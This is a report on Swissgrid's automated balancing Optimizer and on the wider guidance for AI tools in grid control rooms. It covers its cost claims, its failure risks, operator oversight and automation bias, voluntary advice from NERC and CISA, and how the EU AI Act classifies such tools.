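| How Swissgrid activates it | A signal every second | An order at least 2.5 minutes before output starts to change |
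| Time to reach full power | 5 minutes | 10 minutes from when output starts to change |
| Price | Generally higher | Generally lower |

(A third product, the primary reserve, responds to the frequency within seconds without any signal from Swissgrid, so it involves no decision.)

The names can be confusing, because the Optimizer now orders the manual reserve automatically. The automatic reserve follows the imbalance second by second, while the manual reserve comes in 15-minute blocks that must be ordered in advance. In *Active Balancing Meeting* (Loser, 2026), a set of slides by several Swissgrid employees, project manager Katja Moehring therefore reduces the decision to how much manual reserve to buy. The automatic reserve covers the remaining imbalance.

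Swissgrid prefers to use the manual reserve first because it is cheaper and because this keeps the automatic reserve free for emergencies such as the sudden loss of a power station. Swiss balancing prices rose sharply after a new bidding process began, according to Neon's *Swiss Electricity Market*. The price gap between the two reserves also grew, by about €45 per MWh for extra power between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, as Swissgrid's *BGM Partner Meeting 2025* (2025) reports. But the manual reserve needs at least 12.5 minutes to reach full power, so Swissgrid has to order it based on a forecast.

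### A forecast shortage of 200 MW

In this example, with invented prices, a forecast shows that Switzerland will be 200 MW short for the next quarter-hour, or 50 MWh. Manual reserve costs €120 per MWh and automatic reserve €220. If Swissgrid orders too much, the automatic reserve has to reduce output elsewhere, which costs €100 per MWh.

| Actual shortage | Cost of waiting for the automatic reserve | Cost of ordering 200 MW of manual reserve early | Effect of ordering early |
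|---|---|---|---|
| 300 MW | €16,500 | €11,500 | saves €5,000 |
| 200 MW | €11,000 | €6,000 | saves €5,000 |
| 100 MW | €5,500 | €8,500 | wastes €3,000 |
| None | €0 | €11,000 | wastes €11,000 |

Each MWh ordered early saves €100 if Switzerland turns out to need it and wastes €220 if not. Ordering one more MWh is worthwhile only if the probability of needing it is above

(*M* + *D*) / (*A* + *D*)

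where *M* is the price of manual reserve, *A* the price of automatic reserve and *D* the cost of removing a surplus MWh. Here the threshold is 69%, so it can be right to order less than the forecast shortage.

The threshold depends heavily on *D*. A hydropower producer may pay Swissgrid for permission to produce less, because it can use the saved water later. If it pays €50 per MWh, *D* is −50 and the threshold falls to 41%. But on sunny days, many hydropower plants are already off and few producers can reduce their output. In the same slides, market specialist Francesco Gerini reports that at midday in March 2026, Swissgrid had to pay €400 to €900 per MWh for a 200 MW reduction through the manual reserve. If *D* is 600, the threshold rises to 88%.

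The Optimizer's real calculation is more complicated because it has to choose among many bids. Moehring describes continuously updated forecasts that reach up to two hours ahead, followed by an optimisation that accounts for price, system stability and risk.

### From student theses to the control room

The idea came from several master's theses, according to Swissgrid. The company started a proof of concept in November 2023 and gave operators an advisory version in May 2024. The operators had ordered balancing energy themselves for decades and were sceptical. They hardly used the advisory version, partly because it took too much time. Swissgrid then brought interns into the control centre to help increase its use.

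The teams eventually agreed to try automation, with the goal of using the Optimizer as much as possible. They began designing the automatic version in January 2025 and put it into operation by May (April, according to the roadmap). Automation removed the extra work that had discouraged operators, because they no longer had to read a recommendation and enter the order by hand.

An advisory stage is useful partly because experienced staff reject bad proposals, and their reasons show developers what the tool gets wrong. Operators who hardly use the tool provide few such corrections, which leaves a gap in the evidence. The interns increased the number of cases, but were probably less likely than a veteran operator to recognise a bad order. In its account, Swissgrid mentions no error rate or other standard that the Optimizer had to meet before it could act by itself.

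The gap matters less for balancing than it would for switching, because Swissgrid could check each forecast against the actual imbalance even if operators ignored the advice. Swissgrid could therefore have made thousands of useful comparisons in the months from May 2024.

### What operators still do

The Optimizer now sets how much balancing energy to order, selects which bids to accept, and activates them without approval. Operators keep an overview of the grid and regularly check and categorise the results. By November 2025, the Optimizer was carrying out 96% of activations. The other 4% may include the situations in which operators trusted it least, so it would be useful to know what those activations had in common.

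*Optimizer Autopilot*, Swissgrid's web page on the project, gives the operators' workload as a reason to automate. According to the page, they have hardly any time for analysis on busy days, and the task exceeds what people can analyse in real time. But if operators could not do the calculation in time before, they can't repeat it now to check the Optimizer's orders. Spending three minutes checking each of the 32 quarter-hours in an eight-hour shift would take more than an hour and a half.

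Operators could spend the time that automation saves on supervision, but according to the roadmap, it has freed them for other tasks. They can more realistically watch a few signs of trouble than review individual orders. These signs might include the forecast error over the past hour, the amount of automatic reserve left and whether the input data are arriving on time. An operator could follow these on a busy day, and alarms could help.

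### The savings Swissgrid reports

In November 2025, Swissgrid published a comparison between its operators and the Optimizer:

| | Operators | Optimizer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the imbalance forecast | 81 MW | 51 MW | −37% |
| Manual reserve used | 240 | 302 | +26% |
| Automatic reserve used | 192 | 139 | −28% |
| Counter-activations | 51 | 56 | +10% |
| Projected annual cost | €256 million | €198 million | −23% |

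The slides give the three volumes in GW, but the unit should presumably be GWh. The manual category includes a slower product that Swissgrid stopped using at the end of 2025. A counter-activation corrects an earlier order that was too large or went in the wrong direction, as in the lower rows of the example. The Optimizer causes slightly more of these because it orders more in advance. Swissgrid argued that it "can afford to take the riskier, but economically optimal path".

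The two columns probably describe the same imbalances. Each counter-activated MWh cancels another MWh, so subtracting twice the counter-activations from the total gives a net need of 330 for the operators and 329 for the Optimizer. Two different periods are unlikely to match so closely, so Swissgrid may have calculated what either the operators or the Optimizer would have done on the same days. That would make the comparison fairer, but one column would then come from a simulation.

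The savings also seem large for the amount of energy involved. The Optimizer replaced 53 GWh of automatic reserve and saved €58 million, or about €1,100 per MWh, while the average price gap was below €160 per MWh. The volumes may cover only part of a year, or much of the saving may come from a few very expensive quarter-hours. Figures from the Swiss electricity regulator, ElCom, are consistent with the second explanation. In 2025, 4.5% of quarter-hours accounted for half the cost of extra power from the automatic reserve (Egli, 2026, *Meeting BGM Expertengruppe 2026*). The Optimizer's performance in those periods therefore matters more than its average error.

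In *Swissgrid is ready for the energy future*, part of Swissgrid's annual report for 2025, Bult and Zumwald write that the Optimizer has already saved tens of millions of francs. That fits the projection, which would give about €39 million for May to December. But both figures come from Swissgrid, which built the tool. Swissgrid has published average errors, but none of these accounts describes a specific order that went wrong.

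### Other reasons why costs fell

ElCom's independent figures show a clear decline in very expensive quarter-hours from May 2025, when the automatic version came into use, but they don't isolate the Optimizer's effect. Swissgrid was also working with the industry to improve solar forecasts, which reduced the need for balancing energy. In addition, providers apply a price cap that ElCom recommended (Swissgrid, 2026).

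On 1 January 2026, Swissgrid changed how it charges for imbalances. Every producer, supplier or trader belongs to a balance group, an account that records the energy bought, sold, produced and consumed. Before the change, a group paid a penalty for any deviation from its schedule, even one that helped the grid. Now a group earns money if its deviation reduces the national imbalance and loses money if the deviation increases it.

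ElCom counted 531 quarter-hours with an imbalance above 500 MW in 2025, but only 13 from 1 January to 7 June 2026. The Optimizer didn't cause this drop, since it responds to imbalances rather than preventing them. In the first three months of 2026, Swissgrid also spent €10 to 20 million less per month on balancing energy than a year earlier.

However, the new rule can't explain the whole fall in spending. ElCom notes that costs in January 2026 were far below those of January 2025 but very similar to those of December 2025, before the rule took effect. The Optimizer is a plausible part of the explanation for the earlier fall, along with better solar forecasts.

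### The Optimizer under stress

At the November 2025 meeting, two Swissgrid employees explained why the new rule would be difficult for the Optimizer. Suppose the Optimizer forecasts a shortage of 100 MW and orders 100 MW. Traders expect the same shortage and buy 80 MW more than they need, because the new rule rewards them for it. Switzerland then has a surplus of 80 MW, which the automatic reserve must remove. Each response is sensible on its own, much like the moves that destabilised the simulated grid in Tapia and colleagues' game.

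The forecasting model had learned from two years of data in which traders had no reason to behave this way. A model trained only on recent data would react better to the new behaviour but do worse the rest of the time. Swissgrid therefore considered running both kinds of model and having another learned model combine their forecasts.

The problem did appear under the new rule. According to Moehring, the national imbalance is now smaller but switches between shortage and surplus 23.5 times a day, up from 19.7. Its autocorrelation, a measure of how closely it resembles its own recent past, fell from 0.85 to 0.72. With such frequent switches, the 15-minute blocks that the Optimizer orders in advance may be right when ordered but soon make the imbalance worse.

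By June 2026, Swissgrid had made three changes. The software automatically selects the most accurate forecasting model, some models specialise in the latest patterns, and the optimisation now accounts for the risk that an order will need correcting. With the last change, Swissgrid backed away from the riskier approach it had defended in November. The June presentations don't include the Optimizer's forecast error under the new rule, so it is unclear how well the changes work.

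Faster adaptation also makes testing harder, because a model that specialises in last month's patterns can't spend several months in shadow mode before it goes live. Swissgrid's *ML & Optimization Engineer* (2026), a job advertisement, offers short development cycles and is aimed at someone who enjoys "vibe coding" (having AI write much of the code) but understands that the final details must be "rock solid". Automated tests on past emergencies would be one way to combine short cycles with reliability.

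### Missing data and fallback arrangements

The Optimizer also depends on information from traders about their open positions, the amounts by which their purchases and sales differ. Moehring reports that these can add up to unpredictable changes of more than 150 MW every week. According to Loser, about three quarters of the traders' volume helps the grid and the rest worsens the imbalance. In one of Moehring's examples, traders' positions of more than 90 MW made a bad situation worse while the full automatic reserve was in use. If a large power station had failed then, Swissgrid would have had no automatic reserve left to replace it.

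In a talk included in Egli's slides, Marco Lenzin of Swissgrid explains that the scheduling system sends open positions to the Optimizer one minute after each quarter-hour, but that companies often reported trades late or not at all, which made these positions inaccurate. Since 23 June 2026, Swissgrid has compared their reports with the power exchange's records 15 minutes before delivery and used the exchange's figures if the two differ. This conventional rule may help as much as a better forecasting model.

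For difficult situations, the November presentation lists human operation, monitoring and alarms alongside the new models. It also includes plans for dashboards, joint training, a weekly newsletter and direct contact between operators and developers. These preparations are sensible, but the presentation doesn't specify when an operator should switch the Optimizer off or what should happen if its data stop arriving. The obvious fallback is for operators to order the manual reserve themselves, as they did before 2025. Because the Optimizer handles 96% of activations, they will need regular practice to stay good at this.

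### Why balancing came before switching

Swissgrid gives cost and workload as its reasons for automating. Neither explains why balancing was easier to automate than switching, which also takes up operators' time. The reason is probably the nature of the decision, though this is an inference.

Swissgrid faces nearly the same balancing problem every quarter-hour, about 35,000 times a year, and soon learns whether its forecast was right. Each bid is for at most 100 MW, and each order covers 15 minutes. If an order is wrong, the automatic reserve corrects it within minutes, using conventional control software that doesn't depend on the Optimizer's forecast. A bad switching action has no comparable backup. It can leave the grid in breach of the N-1 rule with no visible effect until a line fails, and reversing it may require coordinating with people at the substation.

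Swissgrid's work on the grid itself is at an earlier stage. *Innovative Ansätze für koordinierte Netzsicherungsrechnungen* (Toletti, 2026) describes a method for coordinating grid-security calculations between Swissgrid and distribution companies. The proof of concept used static data from Swissgrid and two distribution companies that together cover about 8% of Switzerland's peak demand.

The 100 MW maximum applies to each bid, so five wrong orders of that size could create an imbalance of 500 MW, possibly more than the automatic reserve can correct. Separate software that enforces a fixed limit on the total the Optimizer may order per quarter-hour would reduce this risk. An operator could still approve larger amounts after a power station fails.

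After what it calls a successful pilot, Swissgrid is expanding the Optimizer into a set of connected modules that will automate more of the balancing process. Some of the newly automated decisions may be less frequent or harder to correct. For example, a module that determined how much reserve to buy for the following week would get feedback much more slowly, and an order that was too small might go unnoticed until a power station failed.

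## What reliability and security bodies recommend

Swissgrid decided for itself when the Optimizer was ready to place orders without approval. A company facing the same decision can draw on advice from reliability bodies, security agencies, engineers and equipment suppliers. Nearly all of this advice is voluntary, and most of it relies on a person to catch the tool's mistakes. Experiments in other fields suggest that people are worse at catching such mistakes than these advisers assume.

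### NERC's guidance and its newer work

NERC writes binding standards for the North American grid, such as the rule on monitoring alarm software, but its November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations is only guidance. The paper groups its recommendations under technology, organisation, implementation, the interaction between people and AI, and law. NERC holds that the operator should have the final input.

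"Final input" can mean two things. If it means approval before each action, GridOptions meets the condition and the Optimizer does not, since it carries out 96% of activations without asking anyone. If it means that an operator can overrule the tool or switch it off, the Optimizer could meet it too. The second reading is much weaker, because the operator has to notice a problem before doing anything about it. (NERC has no authority over either company, but North American operators will face the same choice.)

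NERC has since turned to AI as a consumer of electricity. In May 2026, one of its working groups published a guideline on data centres, cryptocurrency mines and other large new loads. It is also voluntary, and it does not cover control-room tools. Texas RE's *Large Loads Reliability Guideline* explains that these loads can drop suddenly or oscillate, which limits what operators can do in real time. According to a commentary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects* (2026), the NERC guideline also addresses equipment manufacturers and the developers of such loads, and suggests that NERC may extend its registration rules to cover large loads.

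Stewart and colleagues found no widespread regulation of AI in the electric sector and expect standards to lag behind adoption. They add that many smaller utilities have moved quickly to cloud-based technology, partly because regulators watch them less closely than larger companies. These utilities also have fewer staff to test what they buy, which makes voluntary advice more important to them but harder to follow.

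### The security agencies' advice

The most detailed advice is in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology means the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote the guidance with eight other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It covers every kind of critical infrastructure, from dams to water treatment, and focuses on machine learning, language models and AI agents.

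The agencies want a company to ask first whether it needs AI or whether an established method would do. They illustrate this with an invented company that wants to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The company sets its targets in advance: 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in overall equipment effectiveness. It also requires that the tool's data traffic never use more than 80% of network capacity and that false alarms be rare.

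Writing down targets before buying anything is a good habit, but the only risk the example lists is that staff might replace equipment too early, and a missed failure would usually be worse. The example also uses the word "rare" where it needs a number. Elsewhere, the agencies advise companies to compare false alarms with the base rate of real problems. Suppose a utility runs 1,000 monthly checks on its generators and 10 of them precede a failure. The tool flags nine of those 10, but also 5% of the other 990, or about 50, so only nine of its 59 warnings are real. If the tool wrongly flagged 1% instead, about half of its warnings would be real, and maintenance crews would have much more reason to act on them.

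The agencies recommend testing a tool first on equipment built for testing, then on more realistic systems that are still separate from production. These can include hardware in the loop, where the software is connected to real controllers while a computer simulates the rest of the plant. The tool should enter the production system only after enough of these tests, and then for further testing. This fits the four stages of introduction well, since shadow mode is a test in production where a mistake has no effect.

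Once a tool is in use, CISA and its partners distinguish between passive and active systems. A passive system makes recommendations, which staff can put through the same procedure as any other proposed change. An active system influences control directly, and the agencies urge caution because a problem can grow before operators notice it. They advise companies to limit active control without a person in the loop and to require a person to step in at certain points, such as when a reading crosses a safety threshold. They also say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

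### When to switch the tool off

CISA also says companies should set thresholds for going back to a system without AI. The agencies let each company choose the values. For a forecasting tool, an obvious starting point is the performance of the method it replaced.

Swissgrid's figures could provide such a threshold. The operators' forecasts of the imbalance were wrong by 81 MW on average and the Optimizer's by 51 MW. If the Optimizer's average error rose above 81 MW and stayed there, Swissgrid would have lost its main reason for using it. The company would still have to decide how long to measure the error. A quarter-hour is too short because even a good forecast sometimes misses by 150 MW, but over a month a faulty data feed could waste a lot of money. Several hours might be a sensible compromise, with a separate rule to switch the tool off immediately if its inputs stop arriving.

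A threshold on average error protects against a tool that gradually gets worse, but not against a single very large mistake in an emergency. To guard against such a mistake, the company also needs to limit what the tool may do.

The agencies point out that every AI system adds new ways for the whole installation to fail. They ask companies to cover these failures in their safety procedures and incident plans, including how to bypass or replace the AI. They also recommend an inventory of AI components and everything that depends on them, so that operators don't have to work out during a disturbance which other programs use an AI component's output.

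### Data that leaves the control room

An AI tool often needs data that a company would rather not share. CISA and its partners are most concerned about engineering data, such as network diagrams and lists of equipment, because it stays useful to an attacker for years. Measurements such as voltages and temperatures are normally of little interest after a while. But if a supplier trains a model on them, the model may retain information about how the plant operates long after that.

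The agencies therefore prefer that the control network push selected data out to the AI system, with no permanent connection back in. Attackers who take over the AI system then can't use it to reach the controls. This suits a forecast or a planning tool like GridOptions, whose users read the results on a screen. It doesn't fully suit a tool that acts, like the Optimizer, which needs some path towards the reserves to send its orders. A company can still restrict that path, for instance by accepting only messages that contain an amount, a direction and a time.

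### What to ask of a supplier

Some industrial devices now arrive with AI already built in, and some of these need an internet connection to work. A company can therefore acquire an AI tool without deciding to. The agencies advise buyers to demand contracts under which the supplier

- discloses which functions use AI, which software components they contain and where the models run;
- reports any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take a wrong action;
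- follows a clear policy on what it may do with the company's data, including training;
- lets the customer switch AI features off;
- says whether the product can run on site without constant access to the supplier's cloud.

The duty to report bad advice is the most valuable of these for safety. Suppliers already disclose security flaws, but a forecasting model's failure in freezing rain is not a security flaw. Without a clause requiring suppliers to report such failures, each customer might have to discover the problem separately.

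Large companies can negotiate these terms. PG&E, for example, had Neutron installed at its own plant. Stewart and colleagues observe that smaller utilities often lack the bargaining power to get a supplier to change its product. Some can buy from each other instead. Dairyland Power Cooperative developed a private generative AI model, VoltWrite, and now offers it to other rural cooperatives.

### A "bright line" for generative AI

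Suppliers have also published a proposal, the briefing *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025). It was written by a working group that the International Society of Automation brought together to support research by Tim Roxey, a former chief security officer of NERC. The participants came from companies such as ABB, Hitachi, Honeywell and Schneider Electric, and from NERC and Idaho National Laboratory. The briefing is not an official position of the society.

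The group proposes a "bright line" against using generative AI for autonomous control of systems where a failure would have severe consequences. It argues that generative models are not deterministic, so the same input can lead to different actions. Generative AI may still make suggestions for these systems if a person, whom the group calls the "command broker", makes the final decision.

This concern comes from nuclear engineering. In the 1990s, engineers wanted to replace analogue circuits in nuclear plants with digital devices, but the programs were too large for formal methods, which prove mathematically that software meets its specification. For some systems whose failure would have extremely serious consequences, engineers instead surrounded the complex device with a much simpler one that kept it within safe limits and that they could test completely.

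Repeatability helps engineers reproduce a fault and check that they have fixed it, but it is a poor way to separate safe tools from unsafe ones. Developers can reduce the randomness they usually build into a language model's answers, but this would also make a wrong answer recur more consistently. A conventional neural network that forecasts demand always gives the same output for the same input, yet it can be badly wrong in weather unlike any in its training data. The group also accepts machine learning that adjusts itself during use. Such a model may respond to the same input differently in March and in June, so it doesn't fit the group's own criterion very well.

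The older idea of surrounding a complex device with a simple one is more useful because it works with any kind of model. A fixed cap on the Optimizer's orders would be such a device, and engineers could test its few lines of code completely.

The group also wants AI restricted according to function. In the electric sector, it recommends restricting AI that affects the work of balancing authorities (which keep supply equal to demand) or reliability coordinators, and assessing other uses in generation, transmission and distribution case by case. It isn't clear whether "restricted" means forbidden or only limited. If it means forbidden, a North American operator couldn't copy the Optimizer, although balancing is one of the easier tasks to automate safely. Switching is a transmission task, so it might only be assessed, even though switching mistakes are harder to correct.

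Such rules would normally bind the companies that own and operate the equipment. The suppliers point out that regulators usually have no power over manufacturers, who sell the same products to industries with no regulator.

### CIGRE's survey and NIST's planned profile

CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, studied the use of AI in control rooms. A working group led by Antoine Marot surveyed 109 participants from 26 countries, including 58 system operators, in late 2022 and early 2023. It asked where they used or considered AI and what obstacles they faced. The group also sent a more detailed questionnaire to five system operators and one supplier.

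CIGRE's *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the resulting brochure, describes five uses that the group chose for their maturity and the industry's interest in them:

- forecasts of renewable generation;
- dynamic security assessment, which estimates whether the grid would stay stable in the seconds after a fault;
- help with alarms and reports;
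- visual inspection of equipment;
- congestion management.

All five can be part of an operator's normal working day. The survey is now almost four years old, and most participants answered within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Its results are therefore of little use for judging language models, which have since reached CAISO's outage office and PJM's manuals.

CIGRE cites a warning from finance, where AI is already widespread and the World Economic Forum has raised concerns about over-reliance and a shrinking role for human judgement. People who take less part in decisions may also understand less about the AI's effects. The comparison has limits, because a system operator can't pause the grid to find out what went wrong the way a bank can halt trading.

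In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on a guide for all critical infrastructure. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced it in April 2026 as a "profile", which applies NIST's general framework for managing AI risk to one field. The planned topics include deterministic behaviour, explanations, rigorous testing, fail-safe operation and graceful degradation. A system degrades gracefully if it loses functions step by step and warns its supervisors, instead of stopping all at once or continuing with bad output. For example, an optimiser that loses its price data could switch to a simple fixed rule and alert the operator.

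The concept note lists goals and asks industry for examples, so a company can't yet follow it as a procedure. NIST is also revising the first version of the general framework behind the note, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page.

### Eight arrangements a company can make

Much of this advice is abstract, so the middle column below gives examples of how a control room could apply it. These examples often go a little further than the advice.

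| Arrangement | Example | Who recommends it |
|---|---|---|
| Named decision-maker | The shift roster names the person who may overrule the tool or switch it off | NERC (final input), *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (command broker), CISA (clear roles) |
| Entry and exit criteria for each stage | Managers write down the results that move the tool forward and those that send it back | CISA, Stewart and colleagues |
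| Input and drift monitoring | Software compares inputs with other measurements, and forecasts with what happened | CISA, Sheh and Stanley |
| Logs | Each entry records the time, inputs, output, model version and the person's response | CISA |
| Limits on action | Separate software blocks any order above a fixed size | CISA, *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* |
| Manual fallback | Staff can bypass the tool with one command and have a written procedure for working without it | CISA, Stewart and colleagues |
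| Operator training | Operators learn how the tool fails and regularly do its job themselves | CISA |
| Incident review | Operators, developers and the supplier examine failures and near misses together | CISA |

CISA and its partners want the AI to have its own identity in the logs, distinct from that of any person or ordinary machine. If the AI sent its orders through the shift operator's account, an investigator couldn't tell which orders the operator had chosen.

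The entry and exit criteria are likely to cause the most argument. A project team that has spent two years on a tool will find reasons to move it forward, so the company should agree on the numerical thresholds before the first results arrive. It also helps if someone outside the team decides whether the tool has met them.

A company could adopt all eight arrangements and still depend heavily on the first, because in most of these recommendations a person is the last safeguard against an error that monitoring misses and the limits on action do not prevent.

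### Do people catch the tool's mistakes?

The security agencies list error detection as a benefit of keeping a person in the loop. But they also warn that people may rely too much on AI, miss information that the AI has missed, and lose the skills they need when it fails. They give no figures for the benefit or the risks.

A well-known experiment supports the warning. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right but sometimes missed events. These students responded correctly to 59% of the events the aid missed, compared with 97% for students without an aid. Some also followed the aid's wrong recommendations, even though their training and the instruments, which they knew to be reliable, contradicted the aid.

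These two kinds of mistake are called errors of omission and commission. FirstEnergy's operators made errors of omission in 2003, when they took the lack of alarms as a sign that nothing was wrong. An approval step is meant to prevent errors of commission, but it does not prevent errors of omission, because a tool that misses a problem proposes no action for the operator to approve.

Unlike the students in the simulator, experienced grid operators know the grid, work in a team and are responsible for the outcome, which should help them. But the students had to stay alert only for the length of an experiment, while an operator may work with the same tool for years and see it fail a handful of times.

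That long experience of good results creates a problem for anyone who improves a tool, as this invented example shows:

| | Original tool | Improved tool |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals per day | 100 | 100 |
| Bad proposals | 1 a day | 1 every 10 days |
| Share that operators catch | 90% | 30% |
| Bad proposals that get through | 1 every 10 days | 1 every 14 days |

The improved tool makes a tenth as many mistakes, but operators pay less attention because they are used to its being right, so the number of mistakes that reach the grid falls by only 30%. This drop in attention is an assumption and might be smaller in practice. A company that assumed its operators would still miss only 10% of bad proposals would expect one failure every 100 days, but the failure rate in this example would be seven times as high.

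### Do people lose the skill?

Medicine has some recent evidence on deskilling. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied colonoscopies done without AI at four centres in Poland, before and after the centres introduced an AI system to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the system was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

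The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors to groups at random, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the decline. The doctors examined some patients without the AI throughout, so if their skill did decline, occasional unaided work was not enough to prevent it.

Grid operators may be more exposed to skill loss than doctors in one respect. A doctor who switches the AI off still performs the same examination, but a Swissgrid operator who takes over from the Optimizer has to resume a task that the software normally does entirely. The operator would also be most likely to take over on a difficult day. However, balancing is partly arithmetic, and people may forget it more slowly than a visual skill. Only a test with grid operators could settle this, and neither experiment included them.

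### Three remedies

One way to support human oversight is to improve what the operator sees. GridOptions offers several plans with their drawbacks, so that the operator has to compare them. The security agencies suggest tools that explain their results, but say it is unclear whether such methods are good enough for operational technology. An explanation can also do harm if it makes a wrong answer more convincing. Reducing false alarms would probably help more, since the agencies warn that they distract operators and lead to further mistakes.

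Practice without the tool is the most direct remedy for skill loss. CISA and its partners recommend that staff maintain their operational skills alongside the AI, but don't suggest how often they should practise. If the Optimizer really saves €58 million a year, operating the live grid manually for one day each month would cost about €1.9 million a year. Practising on a simulator is cheaper and can include emergencies. Operators could also write down their own estimate of the imbalance a few times per shift before looking at the Optimizer's. That would take a minute or two and would show the company whether their judgement was getting worse.

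Independent checks help catch errors that both the tool and the operator are likely to miss. The agencies recommend training staff to verify AI output with other sensors, or even their own senses. In a control room, staff could take a second measurement, phone a power station or run a separate program. The check is of little use if it relies on the same data as the tool, such as the false declaration from the Dutch plant that was producing 70 MW.

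## Who answers for the system: the EU AI Act and New York's reporting order

NERC, the security agencies and the equipment suppliers let each company choose its own safeguards. Lawmakers and utility regulators have begun to limit that choice. From December 2027, the European Union's AI Act will attach legal duties to certain AI systems in electricity supply. New York took a lighter approach in September 2026, when it ordered its utilities to list the AI they use. Such rules matter most after an accident, when someone has to work out whether the vendor, the utility or the operator on shift made the mistake.

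### When a grid tool counts as high-risk

The AI Act bans a short list of practices and reserves its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists uses that make a system high-risk. Point 2 covers AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A tool for the electricity industry is therefore high-risk under this point only if it is a safety component.

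Under the 2024 definition, a component counted as a safety component if it fulfilled a safety function or if its failure would endanger people or property. The second condition, read broadly, could have covered much of the software in a control room, since a bad enough forecast can contribute to a blackout. EU lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026, partly because they thought the definition might reach too far. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describe a narrower test, under which a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property. A system meant solely to optimise performance, make a service more efficient or automate a task does not have a safety function.

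The provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the company that uses it. A utility that builds its own tool is both, so it decides what the tool is for. But it can't pick the most convenient description, because the Act derives the intended purpose from the instructions, the technical documentation and any sales material. A vendor that advertises protection against blackouts would struggle to argue later that its product only saves money.

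The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) explain how the Commission reads the test. According to a summary by an Irish law firm, McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a safety component must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure. It can do so in six ways:

- by detecting situations that may directly lead to physical harm;
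- by detecting maintenance needs that may directly compromise the infrastructure if nobody deals with them;
- by preventing harm through direct protection of the infrastructure;
- by controlling or limiting possible harm;
- by mitigating the consequences of harm;
- by controlling or supervising another system that does any of these things.

The draft adds the condition that the deployer must be a "critical entity", a company its government has designated under a separate EU directive. The same tool can therefore be high-risk at one utility and not at another. A utility doesn't have to tell its vendor about the designation, but it can demand compliance with the high-risk rules in its purchasing documents.

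Annex III doesn't include this condition, and a court might reject it. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The draft came out about seven weeks before lawmakers adopted the amendment, so some of its examples may need revision.

### A forecast, an adviser and a controller

The European Commission gives examples on both sides of the line, some of them hard to tell apart:

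| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| Detecting anomalies in grid data to support decisions on critical functions, such as grid stability or shutdown | Detecting anomalies in grid data for an operator to check |
| Monitoring traffic and adjusting the traffic lights | Analysing traffic flow without directly triggering changes |
| Cameras, radar and drone controls that protect an electricity site | Patrol robots in a heating plant that can only detect problems |
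| A pressure sensor in a water network | Predicting power outages and warning the control room |

A demand forecast is the easiest of the three kinds of tool to classify. The Commission puts it outside the high-risk class, which carries the Act's strictest duties, because other systems handle the core safety functions. It treats a 15-minute forecast of grid imbalances the same way. It concedes that a malfunction could mislead market players, affect grid stability and disrupt supply, but considers the link between the forecast and the harm too indirect.

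TenneT's congestion adviser, GridOptions, is harder to classify. Two of its five objectives concern security, which suggests a protective purpose. But relays would still disconnect an overloaded line if the advice were wrong, and operators managed without the tool before. The Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas points out that human involvement does not rule out a high-risk classification under the draft guidelines, so TenneT couldn't rely only on a person making the choice. Yet several of the Commission's electricity examples seem to depend on human involvement, including the anomaly detector whose output an operator checks.

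A tool that helps operators plan the next day is probably not a safety component, but that would be much harder to argue for a tool that tells them which line to open during an emergency. The Act also applies only to systems that infer from their input how to produce an output. The first version of GridOptions contains no learned model, so TenneT might argue that it isn't an AI system at all.

The Commission excludes the outage warning system in its example partly because a false warning creates no outage. But a missed warning can contribute to one, as missing alarms did at FirstEnergy in 2003. The same problem would affect any advisory system.

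Whether an automatic controller counts as a safety component depends on its purpose. A program that disconnects customers to stop a cascade would almost certainly qualify, because it exists to limit harm. The case is less clear for a program like Swissgrid's Optimizer, which is only an illustration here because Switzerland is outside the EU. Swissgrid automated the activation of balancing energy to cut costs and workload, and the recitals exclude systems that solely optimise or automate. But balancing also keeps the frequency within safe limits, and the Commission's traffic-light example suggests that a program that directly controls flows can have a safety function even if it also improves the service.

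The Act therefore ranks tools differently from the four stages of introduction, which measure how much authority a tool has. It may classify a monitor that never sends a command as high-risk, but not a program that orders hundreds of megawatts by itself.

### The duties from 2 December 2027

The duties for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 as originally planned. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that this is a fixed date, which does not depend on whether the technical standards are ready. The Act places the duties in Articles 8 to 27 and a few later articles. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes its core requirements as unchanged by the 2026 amendment. In the wording of 2024, the main ones for a grid tool are these:

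| Duty | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Articles 9 and 26) | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks throughout the system's life, and test it against criteria chosen in advance | Follow the instructions for use |
| Logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Build in automatic logging and keep any logs it controls for at least six months | Keep any logs it controls for at least six months |
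| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | Design the system so that people can understand, overrule and stop it | Assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority |
| Monitoring after release (Articles 72 and 26) | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs | Watch the system in use, and suspend it and inform the provider if it presents a risk |
| Serious incidents (Articles 73 and 26) | Report to the national authority | Inform the provider at once, then the authority |

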